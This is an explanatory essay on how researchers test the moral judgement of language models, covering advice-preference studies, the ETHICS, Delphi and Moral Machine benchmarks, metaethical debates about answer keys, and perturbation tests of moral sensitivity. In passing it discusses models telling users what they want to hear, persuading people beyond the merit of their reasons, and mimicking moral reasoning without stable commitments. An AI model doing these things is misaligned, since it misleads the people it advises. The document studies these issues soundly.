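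Judges identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer one, so the more advanced model was, if anything, easier to spot. Judges agreed more with people on the non-moral questions and more with the models on the personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers in one or two very short sentences with occasional spelling mistakes, until they matched the human answers in length and number of errors. With these rewritten answers, judges identified the source less accurately and no longer preferred the machine on personal dilemmas.

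This is weaker evidence than it seems that polish produced the preference. The older model's lead on personal dilemmas was not statistically clear before the rewriting, so there was little lead to remove. Cutting an answer to under 120 characters may also remove some of its reasons along with its polish. Length and typing errors did not predict whether judges agreed with an answer, which also counts against a simple explanation based on style.

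People may prefer machine-written prose for much more than verdicts on conduct. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers in 14 languages made over 2,100 choices between statements of a story's moral, and consistently preferred those written by a language model. This makes it less likely that the earlier results reflect only American tastes, but also harder to treat those results as a sign of special skill at judging right and wrong.

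#### Agreement

People tend to think well of advice they agree with. In Aharoni's experiment, the machine's lead on agreement, at −2, was larger than its lead on virtue. In Garcia's experiment, the newer model was less likely than people to endorse sacrificing one person for several in the personal dilemmas. A judge who thinks it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save several others will therefore agree with more of that model's verdicts, whether or not its arguments are good.

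Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, show how large this effect could be. They had GPT-4o write four sentences of altruistic advice and four of egoistic advice for each of six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. The altruistic advice is to honour the promise, and the egoistic advice is to take the extra money. Participants who read altruistic advice rated its quality 79 out of 100 on average, and those who read egoistic advice rated it 39. Telling some participants that the author was a philosopher with a PhD made no difference to these ratings.

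The participants may have rated some advice higher only because they agreed with it, or because it really was better. Telling someone to keep a promise to his uncle may be better advice than telling him to break it for a hundred dollars. The ratings fit both explanations equally well. To decide between them, a researcher would need a standard for good advice that does not come from the raters.

#### Persuasion

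Christian Terwiesch, one of Meincke's co-authors, worries in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a persuasive adviser can also persuade you that its advice is good. Copying Appiah's style does not remove this problem, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their judges assessed the substance and the writing together.

In their second experiment, Landes and colleagues had 490 people talk to a live model called AdviceAI, which they instructed to give half of the participants useless advice. It told one person whose teammates were not doing their share of the work to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. All participants then received prewritten, sensible-looking advice on a dilemma they had already answered. Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale,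 and having received useless advice earlier made no significant difference to the size of the shift.

A third experiment varied the reasons given with each recommendation. Recommendations with good reasons persuaded people no more than recommendations with none, although patently absurd reasons may have put people off. If a bare recommendation can sway people this much, the fact that advice persuades them is poor evidence that it contains good reasons, whether it comes from a columnist or a chatbot.

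None of these experiments let a judge question both a human and a machine about morality and follow up on weak answers, as the original moral Turing test called for. AdviceAI was interactive, but participants talked only to a machine. The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones write better, and Garcia and colleagues expect that the size of the preferences and the rate of detection will need to be measured again.

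### From preferred advice to moral expertise

Some researchers have concluded from preferences like these that language models have moral expertise and can serve as guides. The philosopher Joshua May thinks this conclusion is premature. He told the UAB Reporter that talk of moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". He thinks plausible advice is not enough, particularly if a hospital is considering letting a model help allocate organs for transplant.

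The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a person reading quickly might have legitimate reasons for struggling to accept an answer that Appiah had thought about at length, and that he sees no reason to trust the average crowd worker over Appiah. The worry about haste is fair. Meincke and colleagues discarded responses given less than twenty seconds after a dilemma appeared, which removed about one in seven of the business students' responses.

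Defenders of these comparisons can reply that we should assess human advice blind too. Appiah's readers have no answer key, so they judge his advice by whether it makes sense to them. He is also an accomplished writer, so if good prose discredits GPT-4's ratings, it should cast some doubt on his reputation as well. His expertise doesn't guarantee the best advice either. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments with a word-search game in which players coached by the top scorers did no better than players coached by low scorers.

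Hiding the source also removes a real prejudice. In Meincke's main experiment, people chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's in 53.7 per cent of cases when they did not know who had written it, and in 46.8 per cent when they did. The two groups read the same advice, so the label alone accounts for the difference. (Garcia's judges also agreed less with answers they took to be a machine's, but that is weaker evidence of prejudice, because someone who dislikes an answer may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it.)

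The defenders seem to be right about the advice. If careful readers who do not know the source keep finding a model's advice as useful as Appiah's, it would be odd to call the advice worse because a model wrote it. But May's objection concerns the adviser. When I ask a friend whether to report a colleague, I rely on more than how well she puts her answer. I may know how her past advice turned out, and I can ask what she would say if the facts were different. A thoughtful paragraph from her is also some evidence that she has thought about my problem, because most people find it hard to write one otherwise. The same paragraph from a language model is weaker evidence of thought, because the model has learnt from so many like it.

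Comparing answers one at a time can also miss a fault that runs through all of an adviser's answers. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that four widely used models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing in a moral dilemma. A reader could find each of those answers reasonable and never notice that the adviser tends to recommend inaction.

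## What counts as a correct moral answer

If language models lean towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas more than people do, the models may be too cautious, or people may be too quick to act. Comparing the two does not show which. To mark answers right or wrong, a tester needs a set of correct answers, which researchers call the ground truth. For many tests of AI, these are fairly easy to get. For example, someone can check whether a photograph shows a zebra.

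Suppose a patient has refused her pill twice and is in some danger, but not yet close to serious harm, and the medicine robot e-mails her doctor. To judge whether that was right, a tester could consult an ethical theory, a panel of ethicists, or a large number of ordinary people. The tester could also accept any action that a reasonable person might defend and mark down only the rest.

### An ethical theory

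Moral theories are attractive because they cover cases nobody has thought of yet. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues drew on several theories to build the ETHICS benchmark in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They argued that computer scientists should not try to reinvent the centuries of thought contained in established theories, and that a theory can help when everyday intuitions conflict. They used more than one theory because people support different ones and picking one would be arbitrary.

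The ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, virtue, deontology (theories built on duties and rules), utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In one deontology item, somebody asks "Could you walk my dog now?" and the model has to judge whether each reply, such as that the neighbours don't walk their dog, is a reasonable excuse. In the utilitarian part, the model ranks situations by how pleasant they are for the person in them, so biting into an apple that turns out to be sour should rank above biting into a laundry capsule.

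No theory actually did the marking. Online workers wrote most of the cases, other workers labelled them again, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. So the theories supplied the questions and a crowd supplied the key. The best model of 2020 averaged 71 per cent on the ordinary test and 48 per cent on a harder version, where random guessing would get 24. Another model, trained on the utilitarian part, rated the death of everyone on Earth as preferable to being in a severe car accident. (These models are now very old, and the scores are of historical interest only.)

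Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained in philosophy, later checked the benchmark in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* They relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the parts on deontology, utilitarianism and virtue. They disagreed with the answer key on 19 per cent of the utilitarian pairs and found that 17 per cent of the utilitarian prompts needed more context. A model could answer 18 per cent of the deontology prompts just by knowing what is physically impossible.

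The last of these figures seems the most damaging, because an item that a model can answer without any reasoning about duties does not belong in a test of duties. The 19 per cent is better evidence that the labels are unsettled than that the crowd got them wrong, since a philosopher has no special authority on which of two experiences is more pleasant.

They also argue that the benchmark misrepresents the theories. Utilitarians need not think that only pleasure matters. A rule utilitarian, who favours whichever rules have the best consequences, can agree with a Kantian that the neighbours' habits are no excuse for not walking the dog. The two disagree about *why* the rule binds, which the item does not test.

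To test a theory properly, the tester would need cases where moral theories disagree. A simple utilitarian would push a man off a footbridge to save five people, for example, and a Kantian would not. The mark would then depend on which theory the tester chose, and a tester who chose utilitarianism would fail every good Kantian. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out moral dilemmas. A theory therefore adds little to the answer key except in cases where plausible theories disagree, and the answers in those cases are only as well supported as the theory itself.

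### The agreement of experts

Ethicists who disagree about theory often agree about cases. A utilitarian and a Kantian will both want a robot to act if a confused patient skips her insulin, though for different reasons. Anderson and Anderson (2014), who had earlier programmed the medicine robot, based their software GenEth on this kind of agreement. GenEth took an ethicist through cases in some area of work and looked for a principle that fitted all the verdicts.

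The ethicist describes two possible actions by how far each satisfies or violates certain duties, using small whole numbers, and says which action is better. GenEth then subtracts one action's numbers from the other's. In one case a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car could take control. Taking control is better by 2 on keeping to the speed limit, but worse by 2 on both respecting the driver's autonomy and preventing imminent harm. The ethicist judges that the car should not take control. GenEth starts with a principle so loose that any action counts as better than any other, and raises the minimum differences the principle requires until it fits every verdict.

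Under a principle derived from six driving cases, an action is preferable if it satisfies any one of five clauses. One clause requires the action to score at least 1 higher than the alternative on keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 lower on preventing imminent harm. So the car takes over from someone who is speeding for no good reason, but not from the driver on the way to hospital.

Another clause unconditionally favours whichever action better keeps the car in its lane. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, this clause favours taking control and steering back, while the clause on imminent harm favours letting the driver swerve, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the principle. They are probably right, but this means that verdicts on which ethicists agree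 are still some way from settling the cases they have not discussed.

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with an Ethical Turing Test in which, despite the name, nobody has to identify a machine. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatments, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. On each question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system.

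This result is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the rate is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. GenEth had also learnt from the cases in 60 per cent of the questions, and its principle was built to fit the verdicts on those cases. Agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the project's verdicts, but not that the system can extend those verdicts to new cases.

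Most of the disagreement was about refused treatments, and whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions that ethicists genuinely disagree about. They expect such disagreement to be rarer than relativists suppose, partly because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

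The rule is sensible for a designer who can choose what to automate, but it is hard to follow once the robot is on the ward. When the patient refuses her pill, even waiting is a decision by the robot. The rule also doesn't help much with a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

### Strict, flexible or unpredictable

Even a principle that every ethicist accepted would contain words like "harm" and "autonomy", which the machine would have to apply. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan considers three ways to give a machine its moral terms and argues that all of them go wrong.

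A programmer can define a moral rule's terms in advance, but the rule then becomes too strict. For example, a programmer might turn Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means into a ban on physically injuring anyone who is not injuring someone else. A robot obeying this ban could not risk breaking a patient's rib to restart her heart. Kant himself sometimes seems to have thought that people may not lie even to a murderer looking for his victim, which most people find unacceptable.

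If the programmer instead leaves the machine free to interpret the words, it may interpret them too loosely. In the film *I, Robot*, the central computer uses a law against letting humans come to harm to justify enslaving them for their own good. Alternatively, the machine can learn the meanings from human behaviour. But people steal and kill, so the machine may do the same, perhaps more effectively, and its designers will find it hard to predict what it has learnt.

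Arvan uses GenEth to illustrate the trilemma, and the clause about staying in lane looks like a good example of excessive strictness. The examiner faces the same problem, because even if the key awards marks for respecting autonomy, she still has to decide whether an e-mail to the doctor at two o'clock fails to respect it. A strict definition will produce absurd marks in some cases, but if the definition is loose, two examiners could mark the same answer differently.

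Arvan believes that people cope by imagining possible pasts and futures and negotiating over what their terms should mean, and that machines could learn to do the same. Language models have since made the trilemma look too pessimistic. They learn moral words from an enormous record of people using them and arguing about them, and can learn much more from this than from behaviour alone. The philosopher Seth Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that the best models usually give a more sensible answer to a moral problem than most people would. Unpredictability remains a worry in unusual cases, where models have less of a record to learn from.

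### The majority of a crowd

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements by ordinary people about everyday situations. The judgements all came from existing datasets that crowdworkers had labelled, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. A user could type in a situation and get back a judgement such as "It's bad". To evaluate these replies, the builders asked three crowdworkers whether each was plausible and took the majority answer.

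There is a decent case for asking a crowd which moral answers are correct. Moral rules apply to everyone, so it would be odd if only philosophers had a say in them. Ordinary people have also been in many situations that no theory discusses in detail. With enough annotators, one person's careless answer makes little difference.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to almost every part of the Delphi project. Some of Delphi's judgements were not moral ones, such as the health advice that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. Where the source datasets recorded who the annotators were, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States.

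Talat and colleagues' main objection was that Delphi's builders presented it as a description of people's moral views, although a system that replies "you shouldn't" is telling the user what to do. A description of people's views is better for including conflicting judgements, but advice that includes them contradicts itself, and averaging them only hides the contradiction. Talat and colleagues add that moral views change through argument and dissent, so an average of today's opinions cannot replace the debate. This seems right, though it is a stronger objection to treating the majority view as final than to consulting it.

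Some benchmarks get a clear majority by discarding the cases on which people disagree. For the longer stories in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues took posts from an online forum and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, also leaves out examples with split votes. As a useful minimum, the remaining items test whether a model knows what nearly everyone in some group thinks. But groups differ in their moral judgements. The ETHICS answer key came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and annotators in India agreed with 93.9 per cent of its commonsense answers.

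#### Keeping the disagreement

The Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, recorded the disagreements among its participants. Participants saw crashes in which somebody had to die and chose whom the car should spare. The survey collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It varied nine factors, including age, social status, the number of lives at stake and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Researchers estimate how much each factor changes the probability that people will spare someone, holding the others constant. This gives nine numbers for people and nine for any model that takes the survey, and the distance between the two sets shows how far the model's preferences are from the human average.

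Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, found that the models of the time broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving more lives, but tended to hold them more uncompromisingly. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's MINT Lab, some of GPT-4's preferences measured above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. A 2024 test of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that updating a model did not reliably bring its preferences closer to people's.

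Larger models seem to match human preferences more closely. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations and found that the distance from human preferences, *D*, falls with the number of parameters, *S*, roughly as *D* ∝ *S*^−0.10. At that rate, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance by about 21 per cent, and a thousandfold increase halves it.

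Takemoto treats this as an improvement in moral judgement, but whether it is one depends on what people prefer. Social status is one of the nine factors. If the participants tend to spare an executive over a homeless man, a model that does the same scores better.

#### A crowd that splits 60 to 40

Suppose a hundred annotators judge a long list of cases and split 60 to 40 on every one. One model always gives the majority's answer. Another answers in the same proportions as people, giving the majority's answer 60 per cent of the time and the minority's 40 per cent. Their scores depend heavily on the measure:

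| Measure | Always gives the majority answer | Answers in the same proportions as people |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the majority answer is the key | 100% | 60% |
| Average agreement with one annotator picked at random | 60% | 52% |
| Distance from people's 60 per cent | 40 points | 0 points |

The 52 per cent is the chance that the model and the annotator both give the majority answer or both give the minority one (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The always-majority model does better on the first two measures and worse on the third, which is the closest to the one the Moral Machine used. GPT-4's exaggerated preferences make it look rather like the always-majority model.

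If each case has a correct answer, which model is morally better depends on how often the majority is right. Call that share *q*. The first model, which always agrees with the majority, is right in a share *q* of the cases. The second, which agrees with the majority in 60 per cent of cases, is right in a share 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*). The first therefore does better whenever *q* is more than a half. That is a reason to follow the majority if it is usually right, but a score of 100 per cent doesn't show whether it is, because the tester took the answer key from the majority.

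The proportional model is also inconsistent, whichever side is right. If the question is whether to call the doctor over a competent patient's objection, it will call for about six patients in ten, for reasons unrelated to the patients. The always-majority model treats like cases alike, but it ignores the views of the other 40 people. I would not want either as an adviser. A better adviser would explain that people disagree about cases like this and why, but none of the three measures would give it credit for that.

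### Can there be a key at all?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that nobody can benchmark ethics in the way that researchers benchmark other abilities. Their case has these steps:

1. A benchmark combines a set of cases with a metric, and it needs a ground truth to compare a system's outputs with.
2. A benchmark for ethics would need to record which decision is *in fact* right in each case.
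3. This assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them, which many philosophers deny.
4. The keys that researchers actually use record something else, such as what people say about trolley problems.
5. Even if there are moral facts, a system out in the world will meet situations unlike any in the dataset, and mistakes in some of those will do serious harm.
6. So a benchmark cannot show that a system is ethical.

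LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine. It records what people say they would want a car to do, and it is a fallacy to infer directly from that what the car ought to do. Philosophers also design dilemmas to bring out the tension between moral theories, so LaCroix and Luccioni think it is a mistake to expect a dilemma to have a correct response that could go into an answer key. They worry that a company whose car scores well will nevertheless advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's. They would prefer researchers to talk about "values" and to state whose values they mean.

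A moral realist believes in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, so she will accept the assumption in the third step. She may be more certain that it is wrong to torture a child for fun than she is of any argument to the contrary, and she can include that judgment in the answer key. She can do this without having settled every moral question, just as examiners can write a medical exam before every disease has a cure. It is harder for her to know which of her confident answers are mistaken. Respectable slave-owners writing a key in 1750, for example, would have marked an abolitionist's answers about slavery wrong.

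Relativists think that moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a society. For them, a good survey of a society may come close to being the ground truth, and the Indian and American annotators may need different answer keys. LaCroix and Luccioni allow that researchers could perhaps benchmark social conventions, but say that this is not what people who claim to measure ethics have in mind. Relativism also has the unwelcome consequence that the slave-owners' answer key would have been correct for their society and the abolitionist would have deserved to fail the test.

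For a constructivist, moral truths are whatever people would agree on under suitable conditions, for example if they were well informed and did not know whether they would end up rich or poor. On this view, an answer key does not need moral facts independent of us all, but a raw survey is not enough either. Asking three crowdworkers whether an answer is plausible hardly meets these conditions. A constructivist would want people who had heard the arguments on each side and listened to those affected. If they would still disagree, the key would have to include more than one answer.

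(Some views offer less. An emotivist, who takes moral claims to express attitudes, could measure only how well a model matches people's attitudes. An error theorist thinks that all moral claims are false and would have nothing to put in the key.)

"Impossible" is therefore too strong. Someone who marks moral answers as correct should say what makes them correct, and LaCroix and Luccioni are right that researchers often don't. But they could do so in several ways, some of which do not require realism. The point about unforeseen situations is independent of these disputes, and it also applies to driving tests. We still use driving tests because failing one is a good reason to keep somebody off the road, even though passing does not guarantee safe driving. LaCroix and Luccioni emphasise that the stakes differ from those in many benchmarks, since a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position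 can only lose a game. This difference is a good reason to be cautious about what a pass shows, but it does not make the test useless.

### A range of reasonable answers

Most researchers have nonetheless kept looking for the correct answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with some ground truth, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. Sixty-six of the papers used fixed sets of cases, ranging from 8 medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. A tester can generate new cases that were not in any model's training data, but if she relies on a ground truth, she also needs a correct answer for each new case.

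Snoswell and colleagues think testers should give up on ground truth except in extreme cases. They start from what the political philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, in which informed and fair-minded people still disagree about moral questions. They believe this holds for most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Such problems have no single answer to score against, and different ways of combining people's answers will give different results.

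Taking a vote can even produce an answer key that contradicts itself when each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators judge whether a robot should accept a patient's refusal. Ana thinks the patient is competent and that a competent person's refusal settles the matter, so the robot should accept it. Ben agrees that the patient is competent but denies that this settles the matter. Cara thinks a competent person's refusal would settle the matter but that the patient is not competent. Ben and Cara both conclude that the robot should not accept the refusal. So most of the annotators think the patient is competent, most think a competent person's refusal settles the matter, and most think the robot should not accept this patient's refusal.

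Snoswell and colleagues would rather judge machines by the standard we apply to our coworkers, whom we expect to be reasonable but not to share all our moral views. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, and treats similar cases similarly. Even its mistakes are understandable. People can then predict what it will do and cooperate with it, even if they disagree with it.

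By this standard, either answer to the 60–40 cases could be acceptable. The always-majority model would do well if it had good reasons for its answers, and the proportional model would do badly if it gave the same patient opposite answers on different days.

Lazar's lab has applied the idea in a test called NoRa, for which its members labelled 190 first-person video clips. They noted what was morally relevant in each clip, what reasons it might give someone to act, and how those reasons could support a sensible course of action. The aim is to see whether a model can produce a coherent and well-grounded analysis of its own. An earlier video test had relied heavily on multiple-choice questions with one right option each, and the lab thought that many of its cases were ambiguous. (MoReBench, a larger test that uses written cases, also marks models on their analysis, against criteria that philosophers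 wrote.)

None of this gets rid of the answer key entirely. Someone has to decide that it would be unreasonable for the robot to let a patient die to save its battery, and that decision is a ground truth about where the acceptable range ends. It is easier to agree on, because people who argue about whether to e-mail the doctor at two or at four can agree that the robot must not ignore an emergency. Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers that assess reasonableness, but they describe the question of whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range as "still untouched".

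A harder problem is that a reasonable view can still be a bad one. Lazar gives the example of a libertarian who bases morality on a selfish principle of non-interference, a view he considers reasonable but arguably bad. A medicine robot with this view might immediately accept every refusal by a competent patient without asking why. It would be consistent and could give a respectable argument about autonomy, but few of us would choose it to look after a relative.

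Lazar is content to tolerate such views in ordinary people but is less sure about very powerful AI systems. One alternative is to build a system around some demanding conception of moral truth. He calls such a system a "loving machine god" and thinks it should terrify anyone who does not share that conception. He would prefer to treat very powerful AI systems as liberals treat the state, and require them to justify their actions in terms that the people subject to them could not reasonably reject.

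If a machine has a definite job, a tester can narrow the range of acceptable answers to suit that job. A stranger on a bus who sees someone refuse a pill can acceptably say nothing, but a nurse who said nothing would be neglecting her patient. People with very different moral views can accept this because they know what a nurse's job is. A tester could therefore require a medicine robot to ask the patient for her reasons without first deciding between Kant and the utilitarians. The limits are much less clear for a general-purpose chatbot, which may be a tutor to one person and a confidant to the next.

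## Testing reasons as well as verdicts

When a patient refuses her pill, a medicine robot might ask why because her answer could change what it ought to do. Another robot might ask only because "ask for her reasons" is on its list of instructions, and then do the same thing whatever she says. A tester who checks only whether the robot asked will pass both.

### The same verdict for different reasons

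Suppose a hospital asks two chatbots about a clear-headed woman of eighty who refuses a hip operation, although she understands that she may never walk again without it. Should the surgeon operate anyway? Both chatbots say no. The first does so because the woman is competent and knows what she is refusing. The second does so because it learned in training that the answer is nearly always no when a question mentions a refusal and a doctor who wants to go ahead.

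The two chatbots show the same moral performance, but only the first is morally competent, because it responds to the considerations that make its answer acceptable. One answer can't reveal this difference, so the tester has to change the facts, as with the medicine robot and the kitchen timer.

If the woman is delirious and mistakes the surgeon for a burglar, the first chatbot no longer treats her refusal as decisive and asks who can decide for her, but the second still answers no. If instead only the day of the operation changes, neither answer should change.

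Asking the chatbots to explain themselves would not help much, since the second chatbot could also write a good paragraph about autonomy. Even if a model's answers change when they should and stay the same when they should, that is only evidence of competence, and it is better evidence when the variants are new to the model.

Proof of competence would also be useful to someone who cares only about results. According to a Nature paper quoted in the UAB Reporter, such proof is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

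### The Nature roadmap

In February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues published a roadmap for testing moral competence in language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating these models as human, lists the three obstacles that the roadmap identifies.

The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises a related worry, that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Psychologists wrote many of the tests to catch human biases and errors, but models have different weaknesses. According to the roadmap, as quoted in the UAB Reporter, some models gave opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a brief open-ended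 reply instead of offering multiple choices. People can be inconsistent too, but few would reverse a moral opinion because of the format of the question.

Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral decision and affect one another, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. A model that applies the rule "lying is wrong" will judge most cases about lying correctly but get the surprise party case wrong.

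The last obstacle is pluralism, which the two accounts of the roadmap explain differently. According to the UAB Reporter, morality varies across cultures and areas of life, so we may eventually need a global effort to write culturally specific tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* instead attributes the problem to the model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. Both problems could arise in the same conversation. If a model gives different advice about caring for an elderly parent in Lagos and in Oslo, it may be responding to real differences in what families there expect of one another, or it may be telling each user what he wants to hear. A tester could tell these explanations apart by describing the same family each time and changing only the opinions the user mentions in passing.

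Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, which use new questions that a model will get wrong if it guesses the expected answer. But a model that answers these correctly might still be insensitive to morally relevant considerations, so they also call for confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence. These tests require the tester to substitute a range of features into each case, some morally relevant and others not.

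### One test, step by step

Moore and Gottlieb's Stanford course slides, *Moral evaluations*, discuss the facsimile problem and give two cases on which such a test can be based. A man and his wife want a child, but he is infertile. In one case, his father offers to donate sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. In the other, the father insists on sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband.

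The case is a good trap because the arrangement looks a bit like incest, which people have condemned in a great many texts. But as it stands the pair changes two things at once, the method of conception and the deceit. If a model accepts the clinic version and condemns the other, we can't tell which difference it responded to. A cleaner test would go like this:

1. Start with the donation at the clinic, with everyone's consent, and ask whether anybody is acting wrongly. Put the question several times in separate conversations, in case the answers vary.
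2. Change one relevant feature. The donation still takes place at the clinic, but the father and the wife hide it from the husband. The model should now judge their conduct more harshly.
3. Restore the consent and change something irrelevant, for instance by moving the appointment from Monday to Tuesday. The judgement should go back to what it was.
4. Keep the consent and add a feature that is usually relevant but does no harm here. The wife is secretly planning a party for her husband's birthday. The judgement should again stay where it was.

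Suppose three models take this test. One condemns anything that resembles incest, another condemns anything that mentions a secret, and the third responds to whether someone is deceiving the husband about his child.

| Version of the case | Condemns what looks like incest | Condemns any secret | Responds to the deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone consents | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The donation is hidden from the husband | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
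| Everyone consents, on a Tuesday | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Everyone consents, with a secret party | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |

All three models get the hidden donation right, so a tester who used only that case could not tell them apart. All three also pass the irrelevant change of day. Only the party case distinguishes the second model from the third, and a fourth model with a subtler shortcut might pass that too. The tester therefore needs many families of cases.

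The tester still has to make moral judgements, but they are easier ones, because the test requires agreement only about which changes to the case matter and in which direction. A person who objects to all sperm donation will disagree with the third model about the first version of the case, but she can still agree that deceiving the husband makes things worse and that the day of the week makes no difference.

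Even trivial changes can affect real models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld. At the very least, a tester who used only one set of labels could have taken a model's preference for a label to be a moral preference.

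### Finding the facts that matter

In all these cases, someone has already picked out the facts that matter. A real nurse on a ward hears a television, sees a half-eaten lunch, reads a long chart, and has to notice among all this that the patient has stopped making sense. The ability to pick out which facts of a situation matter morally is called moral sensitivity. An agent that lacks it will base its reasoning on the wrong facts, even if it reasons well.

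In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that most test cases already pick out the morally relevant details for the model. The writer leaves out irrelevant details, chooses loaded words like "steal" or "save", and ends with a question that makes clear that the choice is a moral one. Readers also assume that a writer mentions only what matters, so every detail included looks important.

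They therefore ran two experiments, each with twelve cases. They asked six language models and a group of ordinary people to work through each case in five parts: identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, say what reasons they provide, combine these into a judgement, and note any further information that would help. Other people then saw two of these responses at a time, without being told who had written them, and chose the better one on each part. (This is much like the comparative moral Turing test, except that it asks about five skills separately.)

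The first experiment used published cases, and no model did significantly worse than people on any part. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took new cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and added irrelevant details around the relevant facts. On these cases, three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features, and none did better.

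Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the differences are modest. They analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β so that the probability of system *i* beating system *j* is

e^β*ᵢ* / (e^β*ᵢ* + e^β*ⱼ*).

The human responses have a strength of 0. In the first experiment, GPT-4o had a strength of 0.33 for identifying features, which means that judges would prefer it to the human about 58 per cent of the time. The weakest model in the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a strength of −0.35, so judges would prefer it about 41 per cent of the time. They would prefer the other two models that fell behind the human, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model, about 45 and 47 per cent of the time, respectively.

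The comparison also somewhat favoured the humans, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several people's answers to each case but used each model's first answer. This can't explain the reversal, since they did the same in both experiments.

It is less clear that noise caused the reversal. The second experiment also used new cases, which could not have been in the models' training data, and removed the loaded words. Any of these changes might have caused the reversal. To isolate the effect of noise, a tester would have to present the same new cases with and without it.

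Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and judges rated them no higher than the laypeople on any of the five parts. Perhaps training in philosophy does not help people notice what matters in an everyday situation, or it does help but judges without the training could not see the difference.

#### A thousand cases

The lab's next study compared clean and noisy versions of the same cases. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had AI models write several thousand short cases and kept 1,000 of them. The cases covered five kinds of moral concern, such as harm and loyalty, in settings that ranged from friendships to public institutions. The researchers then added noise by putting an unrelated story with an emotional or neutral tone before the case, inserting irrelevant details into the case, or placing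 the case after an unrelated chat.

The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each version. They measured whether the lists stayed the same across versions, and did not ask people whether the lists were good. A separate program turned each feature into a series of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then matched each feature with the most similar one in the other version's list and averaged the similarity scores, where 1 means the same meaning.

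The similarity between clean and noisy lists averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, while lists from unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. The score of a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, fell to roughly the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure.

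This is good evidence that these kinds of noise no longer seriously disrupt strong models. Kilov and colleagues warn that a model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable. Their comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this, because such a model would score just as highly on the unrelated cases.

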